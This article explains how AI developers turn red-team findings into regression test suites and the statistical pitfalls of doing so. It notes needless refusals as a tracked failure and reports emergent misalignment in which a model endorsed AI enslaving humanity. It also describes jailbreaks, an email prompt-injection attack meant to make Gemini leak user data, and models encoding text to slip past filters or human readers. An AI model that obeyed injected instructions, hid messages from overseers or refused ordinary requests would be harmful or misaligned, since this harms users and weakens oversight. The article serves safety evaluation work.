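# Turning exploratory red-team findings into standing regression tests for AI models

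## Open-ended probing, fixed test suites, and why developers join them

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Developers train the models further to refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth, but this training works imperfectly, so they also have testers try to make the model misbehave, usually before a release and sometimes after it. This is called red teaming, which Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) defines as adversarially testing a system to find its vulnerabilities. The testers may be specialists in child safety or elections, paid crowdworkers, volunteers at a public event, or other language models.

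Developers turn some red-team findings into fixed tests that they run on every later model. Red teaming and fixed testing make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Probing and measuring

In open-ended probing, also called exploratory red teaming, testers choose for themselves what to try, with the aim of finding failures that nobody has listed yet. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns of this sort, in which outside testers get loose instructions and are free to explore. Testers who tried the speech features of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found that it would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice, which a checklist written in advance would probably not have included.

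Probing can't measure how often a model fails. The results depend on who the testers were and what occurred to them that day, so nobody can repeat a session exactly. Anthropic, in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), called red teaming "presently more art than science" and wanted a repeatable process so that different models could share a baseline. A tester who gets one bad answer after forty attempts, each a hunch based on the last, has shown that the failure exists but learned very little about how often ordinary users will run into it. Probing is also expensive, as Ahmad and colleagues admit, and a finding can go out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

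A standing suite is a fixed, versioned set of test cases, with a fixed grading method, that the developer reruns on each new model. "Versioned" means that each edition has its own label, so anyone comparing two scores can check that they come from the same cases. One complete run on one model is called a sweep.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two runs of the same prompts on successive generations of models. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The researchers, who work at the data company Appen, sent all of them to four models and later to the four successors, and human raters scored each reply for harm. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave harmful replies to under 3% of the prompts, compared with 19 to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from between 4 and 7% (GPT-4o) to 26 or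 27% (GPT-5). The Pixtral models from the French company Mistral did far worse than either family in both rounds, but improved.

A regression is a behaviour that an earlier version got right and a later version gets wrong, and the Claude and GPT results show many of them. The study seems reliable on the direction of the change but not on its exact size. Ford and colleagues elsewhere put the overall rise at 10% for Claude and 8% for GPT, which is inconsistent with the rates above, and the panel of raters changed between rounds. The newer Claude and GPT models also refused outright less often, which probably accounts for part of the rise.

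The 726 prompts cover illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. All are in American English, and each tests a single exchange. If a successor had become much worse at medical advice, in Hindi, or in the tenth turn of a long conversation, the two sweeps would have given the same results.

So it makes sense to let red teamers explore freely and to keep their findings. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using red teamers' data to build repeatable evaluations, partly because rerunning an evaluation costs much less than running a new campaign.

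### Regression testing in ordinary software

Programmers have worked this way for decades. When someone finds a bug, the programmer fixes it and adds a small test that would fail if the bug returned, and that test then runs on every later version. Bugs do return, because somebody loses the fix or rewrites the feature and makes the same mistake again. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine, do not count a reported bug as fixed until they have added test cases that would exhibit it, and this rule has left them with many thousands of tests. They also do something close to open-ended probing. Programs called fuzzers feed SQLite garbled input, about 500 million cases a day from one fuzzer alone, and look for anything that makes the engine behave in a new way. Out of billions of inputs, the developers have kept a few thousand interesting ones, which they rerun as part of the standard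 tests. This collection includes every real bug the fuzzers found, though most of the kept cases were never bugs.

### What changes when the program is a language model

An ordinary software test has one right result, which the program either produces or doesn't. A language model usually picks each next word with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore advises running each test several times. If a model passes a test on 75% of attempts, the chance that it passes three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

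The same arithmetic rules out a perfect sweep as the standard. If a model passes each of 200 independent cases 99% of the time, the chance that it passes all of them in one sweep is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A developer who treated any single failure as a bug would be reacting to chance variation in most sweeps. Developers can instead track pass rates and decide beforehand how large a drop counts as a regression.

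But not all of the flipping is noise. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and compared the models in pairs as if each pair were an update. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even when total accuracy rose, at least one right answer nearly always became wrong. To check whether these changes were random, they ran inputs 20 times each, and in 63.8% of the regressions the repeated answers did not vary.

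The regressions were also unevenly spread. In one of the two datasets, 90% of them fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data, so a single accuracy score would have hidden most of what had happened. Ma and colleagues concluded that a regression test should cover a group of related cases and fail when the group's combined score drops past a threshold. The models and percentages are long out of date, but the argument for testing groups still holds. In a safety suite, each group is a category, meaning a kind of failure that the suite tracks under one name, such as election misinformation.

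Fixing faults is different too. A programmer can usually find the faulty line of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts together, and nobody can reliably identify the ones behind a particular wrong answer. Developers have to correct the model indirectly, by training it further on examples of the right behaviour, giving it a standing instruction before every conversation, or adding a separate filter on what goes in and comes out.

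Of the ways to fix a failure, training has the widest side effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and its behaviour also got worse on matters unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions after this training, compared with 0% before. Some answers said, in effect, that AI should enslave humanity.

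Training a model on harmless material can make it less safe, as training on insecure code can. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), researchers trained two older open models on maths problems, sentiment labelling and ordinary code, and afterwards attempts to get harmful answers out of them succeeded more often. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier studies with the same result, and adds that the effect depends on which harmless examples the trainer picks.

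These experiments retrained finished models without including any safety training, so the effect would probably not be the same size in a large developer's own process. Comparisons of released models are more relevant here. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The GPT and Grok successors did worse than their predecessors by more than sampling noise would explain, while the successors in three other families did less harm. The researchers conclude that a newer model "does not guarantee maintained safety". Developers therefore need to rerun the whole suite after any fix, including the categories the fix wasn't meant to change.

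### Once round the cycle

In the simplest form of the cycle, developers probe the model, record its failures, sort them into categories, build test cases, fix the problems, rerun the tests, and probe again. Anthropic's 2024 post on red teaming describes much the same loop, which Anthropic reports having used for election risks, among others. The documented versions have more steps, but an invented failure is enough to show how the cycle works.

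Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant. A tester working without a script poses as a student who has just moved house and asks when she must register to vote. The assistant confidently replies that she has until 20 October. The state legislature moved the deadline to 6 October last year, so anyone who trusted the assistant could lose their vote.

The tester records the exact prompt and reply, how serious she thinks the failure is and why, and which model she was using. Ahmad and colleagues list much the same items for OpenAI's red teamers, except the model. The tester needs to record the model because it keeps changing. A model version is a named release, such as GPT-5. Between releases, the developer can also test checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during or after training, and a failure in one checkpoint may be gone from a later one.

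Next, the company's staff file the report under election misinformation, with two similar reports about polling places. They also have to decide what the assistant should have said, which takes longer than expected because a model's training data doesn't cover later changes in the law. They decide that the assistant should give the date if it has one, warn that dates change, and refer the user to the state election office.

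Then they build the cases, using the tester's question as a seed from which a language model generates many variants, such as questions about other states, questions with bad spelling, or a grandson asking on behalf of his grandmother. The staff check the variants and keep 200. Some of these have no trap, such as a question about what a registration deadline is for, and the assistant should simply answer them. Without them, an assistant that refused to discuss voting at all would get a perfect score. Anthropic once had a similar problem when some of its models scored exactly zero, meaning no bias, on a test of social stereotypes. The result seemed encouraging until a colleague's question led the team to find that the models weren't answering the questions.

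The cases need a grader, which is the rule, classifier or language model that decides whether a response passes. A rule that searches for the wrong date costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses wordings such as "you have until the third week of October". A language model can judge meaning, but it costs more and makes mistakes, so people have to compare its verdicts with their own. The company runs each of the 200 cases ten times, and 620 of the 2,000 replies fail. It now has a failure rate of 31%, where before it had only an anecdote.

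The engineers then retrain the model on examples of the right behaviour. They keep the 200 test cases out of the training data, because otherwise the model might pass just by memorising them. On the next checkpoint, the election category fails 4% of the time. But the engineers run the whole suite and find that the fix has caused a regression in the category for needless refusals. When asked about a library's opening hours, the assistant now tells people to ring the library. The engineers adjust the mix of examples and run everything again. When both categories look acceptable, the company releases the model and reports the results in its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.

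Eight months later, a new version is nearly ready. When the engineers first run the suite on it, the model fails 9% of the time in the election category, although nobody had deliberately changed how it handles those prompts. The suite was built to catch such regressions, and the engineers fix this one before release.

The testers go back to probing without a script. The assistant still answers questions about the deadline correctly, but when one tester asks what identification to take to the polling station, it recommends a card that the state no longer accepts. The suite has no cases on identification, so she writes the failure down and the process starts again. In the same month the legislature moves the deadline again, and the grader marks right answers as wrong until somebody corrects the cases for that state.

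### What the evidence has to settle

In the story, the failure rate fell from 31% to 4%, but that is not enough to conclude that the cycle makes later models safer. The test cases were all of one kind and derived from one tester's question, and a developer can improve the score on them without improving much else. Real users may not have gotten fewer wrong answers about voting.

The other question is whether the suite stays informative. Anthropic wants regression tests to pass nearly 100% of the time. A suite built from old discoveries will reach that rate if the fixes work, but it will also do so if models have changed so much that no model would now fail those cases, even though important failures now occur in areas the suite does not cover.

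## How developers say they turn a finding into a standing test

The student with the wrong voting deadline is fictional, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have published accounts of turning real findings into tests. Most of these accounts date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models since replaced, so they are better evidence of how the practice began than of what the companies do now. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a newer account in 2025, and Anthropic returned to its election tests in 2026. OpenAI's staff give the most detail on the early steps, and Anthropic's give the most on the later ones.

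### Choosing the testers and the model

OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns begin with a guess about where a new model might do harm. The company's staff usually make this guess because they have seen early test results and have an idea of which abilities the model has gained. According to Ahmad and colleagues, they try to pair each area of testing with questions, such as who could do what harm to whom, and then recruit people who know the area. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they worried more about misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. Outside testers can add areas that the staff overlooked.

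OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts to red-team GPT-4, starting in August 2022, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all four companies, reports this number in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a set of case studies. A test suite built from findings can only contain problems that someone on the team thought to look for, so even 41 experts leave gaps in it.

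The staff must also decide which version of the model the testers get. Early in development, testers can use a snapshot without safeguards to get a first idea of the model's emerging abilities and risks. But such snapshots are harder to use and generally don't show everything the model can do. Safeguards are also added later, so some of the findings no longer apply by release. Testing the released product covers what users encounter, but by then they are already using it. OpenAI therefore also gives testers nearly finished versions with some or all of the safeguards on. Ahmad and colleagues think the right choice depends on the goal of the campaign. The choice also affects the test suite. If a prompt worked only on an unprotected snapshot, the model will probably handle it easily in every later sweep, and the developer will learn little from keeping it.

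According to a Frontier Model Forum case study, Microsoft tested both GPT-4 and Bing Chat, the search chatbot it built with the model. More than 20 employees, including lawyers, engineers and security specialists, first probed GPT-4 without Microsoft's safeguards to find as many kinds of failure as they could. As Bing Chat took shape, more than 50 employees tested it in weekly sprints, each focused on a few priority features and risks. They already had a list of risks from the earlier testing, but they found new ones, and Microsoft changed its priorities to investigate them.

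In *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft recommends the same order to customers who build their own products on language models, beginning with open-ended testing. The team then lists the harms it found, with definitions and examples, and gives the list to the testers in later rounds. They keep probing for the listed harms and add new ones as they appear. Microsoft also wants some testers to be ordinary users who aren't trying to break the product, since it can fail them too.

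### Recording and judging a finding

Most of what a tester sees is lost unless she records it in a form others can use. OpenAI's testers usually fill in a set format, with a category for each finding. Ahmad and colleagues say this makes it easier to add good attacks to existing safety tests or to build new ones. One of OpenAI's testing interfaces also shows several responses to the same prompt side by side, so a tester can see whether a bad answer was a fluke. The format works less well for long conversations, for speech and images, and for models that operate other software, and Ahmad and colleagues expect it will have to change.

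Microsoft suggests recording findings in a shared spreadsheet with the date, the input, the output and, if possible, an identifier for reproducing the example. Testers can read each other's entries to get ideas and avoid reporting the same thing twice. Microsoft also warns against treating the examples as a measure of how widespread a harm is. Microsoft's own red team passes the issues it finds to a separate measurement team, which works out how serious each threat is.

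Before anyone can build a test, the company has to decide what the model should have done, because otherwise there is no right answer to grade against. After a campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each example and, if so, whether the response broke it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do.

GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices is a good example. Such imitation could be useful for fraud or impersonation, but most of it was unintentional, and OpenAI treated it partly as a question of ordinary product behaviour. It decided that the assistant should always use one of its preset voices. Staff could then build a test that checks whether the model's speech departs from the reference voice. The testers' recordings contained many accents and kinds of voice, so OpenAI also used them to check whether GPT-4o did as well on ability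 tests, and refused as reliably, whoever was speaking.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what counts as acceptable. The company decides, so it can drop a finding that the tester considers serious if it sees nothing wrong with the model's response.

### Seeds and variants

A tester's prompts are usually too few to measure anything, so developers use them as seeds for larger sets. Anthropic says that experts first try things ad hoc, then start to standardise their prompts and refine the wordings that work as they come to understand the problem. After that, a language model generates hundreds or thousands of variations. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* similarly advises outside developers to write a few dozen queries per category by hand and then expand them with software. Google Research also gets seeds from community groups,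 hoping to hear of risks that its own staff would not have thought of.

OpenAI followed this pattern closely with DALL-E 3. Users write to a language model, which composes the request that DALL-E 3 draws. Open-ended testing found gaps in three areas: images that could spread misinformation, pictures of self-harm, and sexually explicit pictures that testers obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI chose some of these areas for automated tests and had GPT-4 write more prompts like the testers' own. GPT-4 also graded the tests, checking whether the language model refused a forbidden request or rewrote it to comply with the policy before it reached DALL-E 3.

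This design has two weak points that Ahmad and colleagues don't discuss. The grader receives only the request, not the picture, so an innocent-looking request that produces a bad picture would pass. GPT-4 also both wrote the variants and judged the results, so the test could omit a type of request that GPT-4 did not classify as a problem, and the grader could miss it too.

With GPT-4 the path from finding to test was less direct. Testers found that the model could encrypt and decrypt text using schemes such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits that people can't read at a glance. This had caused no harm, but a model that can hide a message this way might get it past a filter or a human reader. OpenAI built evaluations in which GPT-4 encrypts or compresses a text and another model tries to recover it.

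The testers' prompts were of little use as seeds in this case, but they gave OpenAI a question to investigate. The resulting test differs from a software regression test because there is no earlier correct behaviour for a new version to lose. A higher score means the model has become better at something the developer may not want it to do, so the test serves more as a warning.

Generating variants adds test questions much more reliably than it adds variety. Anthropic said that most of its red teaming in 2024 was in English and usually from the viewpoint of people in the United States, though it had joined a Singaporean project that tested models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. If a developer asks a language model for 500 variants of an American voter's question in English, it will mostly get questions that an American voter might ask in English. All 500 may trace back to a few hours'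 work by one or two people, so a score on them may be less well supported than it looks.

### Anthropic's election tests in 2024

The most complete of these accounts is Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024). Anthropic began with Policy Vulnerability Testing, in which outside specialists probe the model in depth on a subject covered by its usage policy. For elections, they included Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism. The testers started with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of identification Ohio accepts, and tried them several times before testing deliberate misuse. They recorded Claude's answers, the correct or preferred answers, and whether a safeguard such as a refusal was triggered.

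Anthropic and its partners found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about registration and voting requirements because it had no access to the internet. They settled on about ten remedies. These included having Claude mention its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), refer people to official sources, and avoid offering personal opinions on divisive political subjects.

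To build the test, staff gave a language model a handful of the experts' questions and asked for more in the same format. This produced over 700 questions about how EU elections are run. Staff read a random sample of 64 and judged 57 (89%) to be relevant extensions of the experts' work. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 95%, so somewhere between 40 and 145 of the questions were probably not relevant.

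Anthropic said that a set of over 700 questions is large enough to cope with this noise. A larger set reduces random variation, but if it were generated in the same way, it would contain about the same proportion of irrelevant questions. The harm is probably modest, because Anthropic put the same questions to each model, so bad questions are more likely to hide a difference between two models than to create one. The 89% also concerns relevance only. A relevant question with an outdated reference answer would make a correct reply look wrong. Anthropic went back to its experts when checking answers took specialist knowledge, but it does not give an error rate for the answers.

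Anthropic then made its fixes and reran the questions. To address the cutoff date, it added a sentence to Claude's system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before every conversation. It compared three models: Claude 2, a research version of Claude 3 Opus with no system prompt, and the public version of Claude 3 Opus with the new one. It reported a 47.2% improvement. Comparing the two versions of Claude 3 Opus isolates the effect of the system prompt, since nothing else differs between them, whereas Claude 2 differs from both in nearly everything. Anthropic's wording applies the 47.2% to all three models together, so it is unclear how much of the gain the system prompt produced.

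The other figure is weaker evidence. Anthropic rewarded Claude during further training for referring people to authoritative sources, and reported that this led to a 10.4% improvement. But it was comparing Claude 2, which had not had this training, with Claude 3 Opus, which had. Claude 3 Opus also differed in many other ways, and might have referred more people to these sources without the reward. The comparison is good evidence that the newer model did better on this test, but poor evidence that the reward was the reason. To measure the reward's effect, Anthropic would have had to train two versions of Claude 3 Opus, one with the reward and one without, which would have cost more and perhaps seemed excessive for one behaviour among ten.

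The experts had found that Claude gave voters wrong information, but Anthropic's two headline gains measure how often Claude applied a remedy, either warning people about its cutoff date or referring them to other sources. Claude could give a wrong registration deadline and still succeed on the first measure by mentioning that its knowledge ends in August 2023. The suite also tested accuracy, but Anthropic did not claim a gain in it.

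Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) recounts that when France called snap elections that summer, Claude could not know the new dates because its training data ended in April 2024. Nobody writing test questions in the spring could have known them either. Anthropic responded by making the cutoff date clearer in the system prompt and in a banner on its website. By the end of the year, it had completed more than a dozen rounds of expert testing and regular tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. During the US election period, its staff tested Claude's responses to misinformation narratives every day. Daily testing can cover new rumours that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it requires staff to keep doing the work.

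### The same tests two years later

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April before the US midterms, describes the company's current tests. The main one has 600 prompts. Half are harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%, which is one mistake if Anthropic ran each prompt once. A model with a true failure rate of about half a percent could still get a perfect score on 600 prompts, and scores this close don't show which model is better.

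A harder test simulates long conversations in which someone works step by step towards an influence operation (a coordinated attempt to manipulate public opinion with fake personas or fabricated content). Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. These scores leave room for a future model to improve, and a drop would be meaningful.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could carry out an influence operation end to end without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When it ran the tasks without safeguards to see what the models could do, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. It judged that even these two would need substantial human direction in practice. Anthropic wrote the test because models had become more capable, not in response to recorded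 misbehaviour. OpenAI had written a test for the same reason after GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could encode text.

None of the scores forms a continuous series from 2024 to 2026. The subjects are much the same, but Anthropic changed both the questions and what it counted as a good answer.

| Subject | 2024 tests | April 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about voting | Over 700 questions on EU elections: accuracy, mention of the cutoff date (47.2% improvement), referral to official sources (10.4% improvement) | Over 600 prompts on the US midterms: whether the model searches the web (Opus 4.7: 92%, Sonnet 4.6: 95%) |
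| Requests for misuse | Refusal rates for harmful questions and for disinformation or political targeting | 600 paired prompts (100%, 99.8%); influence operations over long conversations (94%, 90%) |
| Political balance | Parity across candidates, parties and issues | Even-handedness score (95%, 96%) |
| Influence operations without human prompting | Not among the listed tests | Nearly all refused with safeguards on |

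Some of the changes were reasonable. In 2024 Claude could not look anything up, so the best it could do was admit that its information might be old. By 2026 it could search the web, so reciting its cutoff date instead of checking the answer was unhelpful. A test that still rewarded the old behaviour would have encouraged the model to be less helpful. Each midterm question also comes in three phrasings, so the result depends less on any one wording.

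But the change means outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether Claude gives European voters better information now than it did in 2024. Anthropic also doesn't trace any of the 600 prompts to a particular finding by its experts. It says it based them on how people actually talk to Claude about elections, which is arguably a better source than the Policy Vulnerability Testing questions that seeded the 2024 set.

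Anthropic replaced its election tests again for Claude Opus 5. The system card, published in July 2026, reports fewer failed and borderline responses from it than from Opus 4.8 on the new multi-turn tests. Comparing neighbouring models on the same new test is a sound way to catch a regression before release, but it can't show a slow decline or improvement over several generations. Anthropic released some of its 2024 questions, so someone could run them on a current model, but they would first have to check which answers were still true.

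### Findings too dangerous to publish

Anthropic had tried a similar conversion a year before the election post, on a subject where it could publish far less. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours over six months testing whether Anthropic's model could help someone acquire biological weapons. They learned how to jailbreak the model and used a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public. The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas they studied.

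Turning this into a test is harder than it is for elections. One alarming paragraph doesn't give anyone a weapon, because causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information combined in the right way. So the experts first had to define which information was dangerous, how the pieces combined, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to matter. The Frontier Model Forum's version of the same case adds that the experts identified the barriers a would-be attacker faces, and diagnostic tasks that indicate whether the model could help overcome them. A test built this way measures progress through a chain of tasks instead of counting bad replies.

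Anthropic says the project produced quantitative evaluations and led to training changes and filters, which it put into its public model. By the end, it had more evaluations it wanted to run than when it started. The company considered the details too sensitive to publish, which is reasonable because a good set of test questions on biological weapons might itself help an attacker. As a result, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of how well the conversion worked. Ahmad and colleagues raise the same problem for jailbreaks, which can help attackers if they become known before they are fixed.

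### Google DeepMind's automated attackers

Expert testing is slow, and Google DeepMind has handed much of the probing to language models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the Gemini models, describes the method. Some copies of Gemini are instructed to attack the model under test and try to draw bad responses out of it. Other Gemini models score the responses, for example against a safety policy, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. Staff guide the attackers with policy guidelines, topics in the news, and past escalations, meaning problems that have already come up and needed attention.

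According to the researchers, this yields thousands of useful examples an hour for each area, such as prompts that lead Gemini to give unsafe or biased answers. It has also shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it, because staff can quickly build evaluation and training sets from the examples. Turning a finding into a test takes almost no extra work here, since an automated attacker's output is already a prompt with a score attached.

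A model trained and tested on material from the same attackers may learn the test. For this reason, Google DeepMind keeps a separate layer of checks, called assurance evaluations, which a group outside the development team runs to inform the release decision. The developers hear the general findings but never see the prompts. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, a guide for outside developers, recommends a similar separation. It describes red teaming as a less structured search whose discoveries help improve Google's evaluations.

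Google DeepMind updates the assurance prompts as risks change, and its researchers admit that this makes strict comparisons between model families difficult. They describe the trends qualitatively instead of giving a series of scores. In its election tests, Anthropic faced the same trade-off between covering current risks and keeping results comparable. A developer would need two sets of questions, one fixed and one updated, to do both.

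The automated attackers and Google DeepMind's other automated safety evaluations also gave different results for the same upgrade. Attackers looking for dangerous content succeeded 43.5% of the time against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24.3% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the other evaluations, violations in English text fell by only 0.9% and violations in response to images rose by 1.8%, though *Gemini 2.5* reports no egregious cases among the image violations. The two methods cover different policies, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Attackers that adjust to the model also measure something different from a fixed list of prompts, and their success rate would rise if Google DeepMind used a cleverer attacker, even if the target model didn't change.

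For security, Google DeepMind combined the two approaches. In its test scenario, an outsider sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks Gemini to summarise recent emails, the instructions are meant to make it send the user's private information to the outsider. The goal and setting stay the same for every model, but automated methods develop the wording of the malicious email against the model under test. The researchers then tried the best wordings on 500 conversations that had not been used to develop the attack.

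The method caught a weakness that replaying old emails might have missed. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted two of the three attack methods better than its predecessor, but the third, which invents scenarios such as role-play, succeeded 98.4% of the time, 16.2 percentage points more often than against the predecessor. The researchers attribute this to the newer model's greater ability, which attackers could exploit through more creative language. They trained Gemini 2.5 against this kind of attack, and the success rate against 2.5 Flash fell to 53.6%.

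### Findings that never became tests

All these accounts come from the companies that did the work, and each company chose which cases to describe. The accounts agree on the main steps, but they confirm those steps less strongly than independent accounts would, because the companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum and employ people with similar backgrounds. None of the companies had an outsider check that the process worked as described.

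The more serious gap is that none of the accounts gives the number of findings from a campaign or the share that became tests. OpenAI built tests for "selected subdomains" of DALL-E 3's failures, but Ahmad and colleagues do not explain how it selected them. Anthropic reported results for two of its roughly ten election remedies. The Frontier Model Forum reports that examples from Bing Chat became seeds for measurement, but not how many did or what happened to the others.

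Several things can keep a finding from becoming a standing test. The company may decide that the response broke no policy, or the model may have changed so much that the finding no longer applies. Some findings are too sensitive to circulate. Others are hard to grade, such as a conversation that goes wrong gradually over thirty turns. This last reason is worrying because it would fill a suite with short prompts that have clear answers and leave out slower, subtler failures. Anthropic's election work is consistent with this, since its 2024 examples are single questions and its figures for long conversations come from 2026, but that may equally reflect a change in how people used Claude.

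After a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) asked for enough disclosure to let outsiders assess a red-teaming exercise. They noted that a company's own predictions about a model's effects shape who joins the red team, what the team looks for, and what the company does with the results. They accepted that companies have reasons for secrecy, including proprietary data and the risk of helping attackers. They also suggested testing models with and without their safeguards to see what effect the safeguards have.

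A developer would reveal very little by publishing how many findings its testers recorded in each category and how many of those became standing tests, since it could do so without including any prompts. OpenAI asked its testers to record a category and a severity rating for their findings, so it could probably have produced these counts from its own files.

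## What a suite's score can and cannot show

A developer can use a suite to measure each new model's failure rate and compare versions. But the rate can fall even if the models have not become safer. Testers build suites from prompts that elicited failures, and some of those failures happened by chance and may not recur.

### Progress without a fix

Suppose a developer has 10,000 test prompts. Its model fails 9,000 of them 1% of the time. The other 1,000 are weak spots, which the model fails 50% of the time. Testers try every prompt once and keep the failures as a suite. On average, they get these numbers:

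| | Ordinary prompts | Weak spots | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of failure on each try | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Failures on the first try (the suite) | 90 | 500 | 590 |
| Failures when the same model reruns the suite | 1 | 250 | 251 (42.5%) |

The model failed all 590 prompts when the testers found them, but the same model fails only about 42.5% of them when the developer reruns the suite. If the developer had retrained the model in between and the training had done nothing, failures would still have dropped by more than half, and the developer would probably have credited the training. The drop is a selection effect. The testers kept each prompt because the model failed it once, so the suite includes every prompt that drew an unlucky answer that day and omits the 500 weak spots that happened to pass.

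The distortion grows if testers try each prompt several times. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training method that collects programs whose output a small model predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. A program that the model predicts correctly 99% of the time still has a 3.9% chance of being collected, and one that it predicts correctly 90% of the time has a 34.4% chance. Under the same rule, the developer with 10,000 prompts would collect about 1,290 failures, and only 37% of them would fail on a rerun. People who probe by hand often retry a promising prompt until it fails, so their findings probably include a fair number of flukes.

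The error can also make an unchanged model look as if it has seriously regressed. If the developer reruns the 590 prompts, sees 339 pass, and files those as fixed, about 126 of the 339 will fail on the next run of the same model.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a set of very hard academic questions, filtered with the aim of excluding any that existing models could answer. Models still scored above zero on the finished exam. The paper attributes this to randomness in the models' answers and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

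Choosing whole categories by their results has the same effect. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan trained a small model on harmful medical advice to see which other behaviours would get worse. He tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run and picked the two that had shifted most. One was whether the model turns down chances to gain resources or influence for itself. The rate of good answers for that behaviour dropped by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and by 12 points when he wrote new questions. Kaplan's first estimate was imprecise, and he notes that some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a category because its effect looked large.

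The remedy is to rerun the old model on the finished suite and use that result as the baseline. In the example, the developer should compare its retrained model with 42.5%, not 100%. The company in the voting story effectively did this when it measured its 31% on newly generated variants after the tester had reported the failure.

### Why the next model looks safer

Resampling the baseline isn't enough when the developer compares two models. Suppose a second model is exactly as unsafe as the first, with 1,000 weak spots among the same 10,000 prompts, but its weak spots are independent of the first model's. Each prompt in the suite then has a one in ten chance of being a weak spot for the second model, which will fail about 5.9% of the suite. The first model fails 42.5%, so the second looks seven times safer. About 941 of the second model's weak spots are outside the suite.

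A real successor usually shares some weaknesses with its predecessor, since the developer trains both in similar ways. If the two models shared half their weaknesses, the successor would fail about 22% of the suite. Its failure rate would appear to have halved, although its rate on all 10,000 prompts would still be 5.9%.

This happens in practice too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used one model at a time to filter the easy questions out of four language-understanding test sets, then scored 18 models on what was left. On one of the sets, most models scored 80 to 90% on the full list of questions, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had done the filtering. The models' ranking also depended on which one had done the filtering. No model's rank improved on questions it had filtered itself,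 and all but the weakest models fell several places.

They found signs of the same effect in questions that people had written to fool a particular model, a method closer to red teaming. That model scored clearly below chance on them, while most of the others scored about at chance. This evidence is thinner because there were few such datasets to study. The models are also small and old by today's standards, but the effect comes from how researchers chose the questions, and there is no obvious reason why it would disappear in larger models.

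Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A safety suite could collect disputed cases in the same way. If two members of staff disagree about whether a reply about a legal drug was acceptable, one of them will probably count it as a failure, and a tester may well record it as one. The suite would then measure, in part, whose view a new model's replies match.

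Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that tests built from failures reward models that are "different without being better", since a new model can score well just by making different mistakes from the old one. They also argue that the tests may leave out skills the old model had already mastered. Samuel Bowman also worked on the filtering experiments, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

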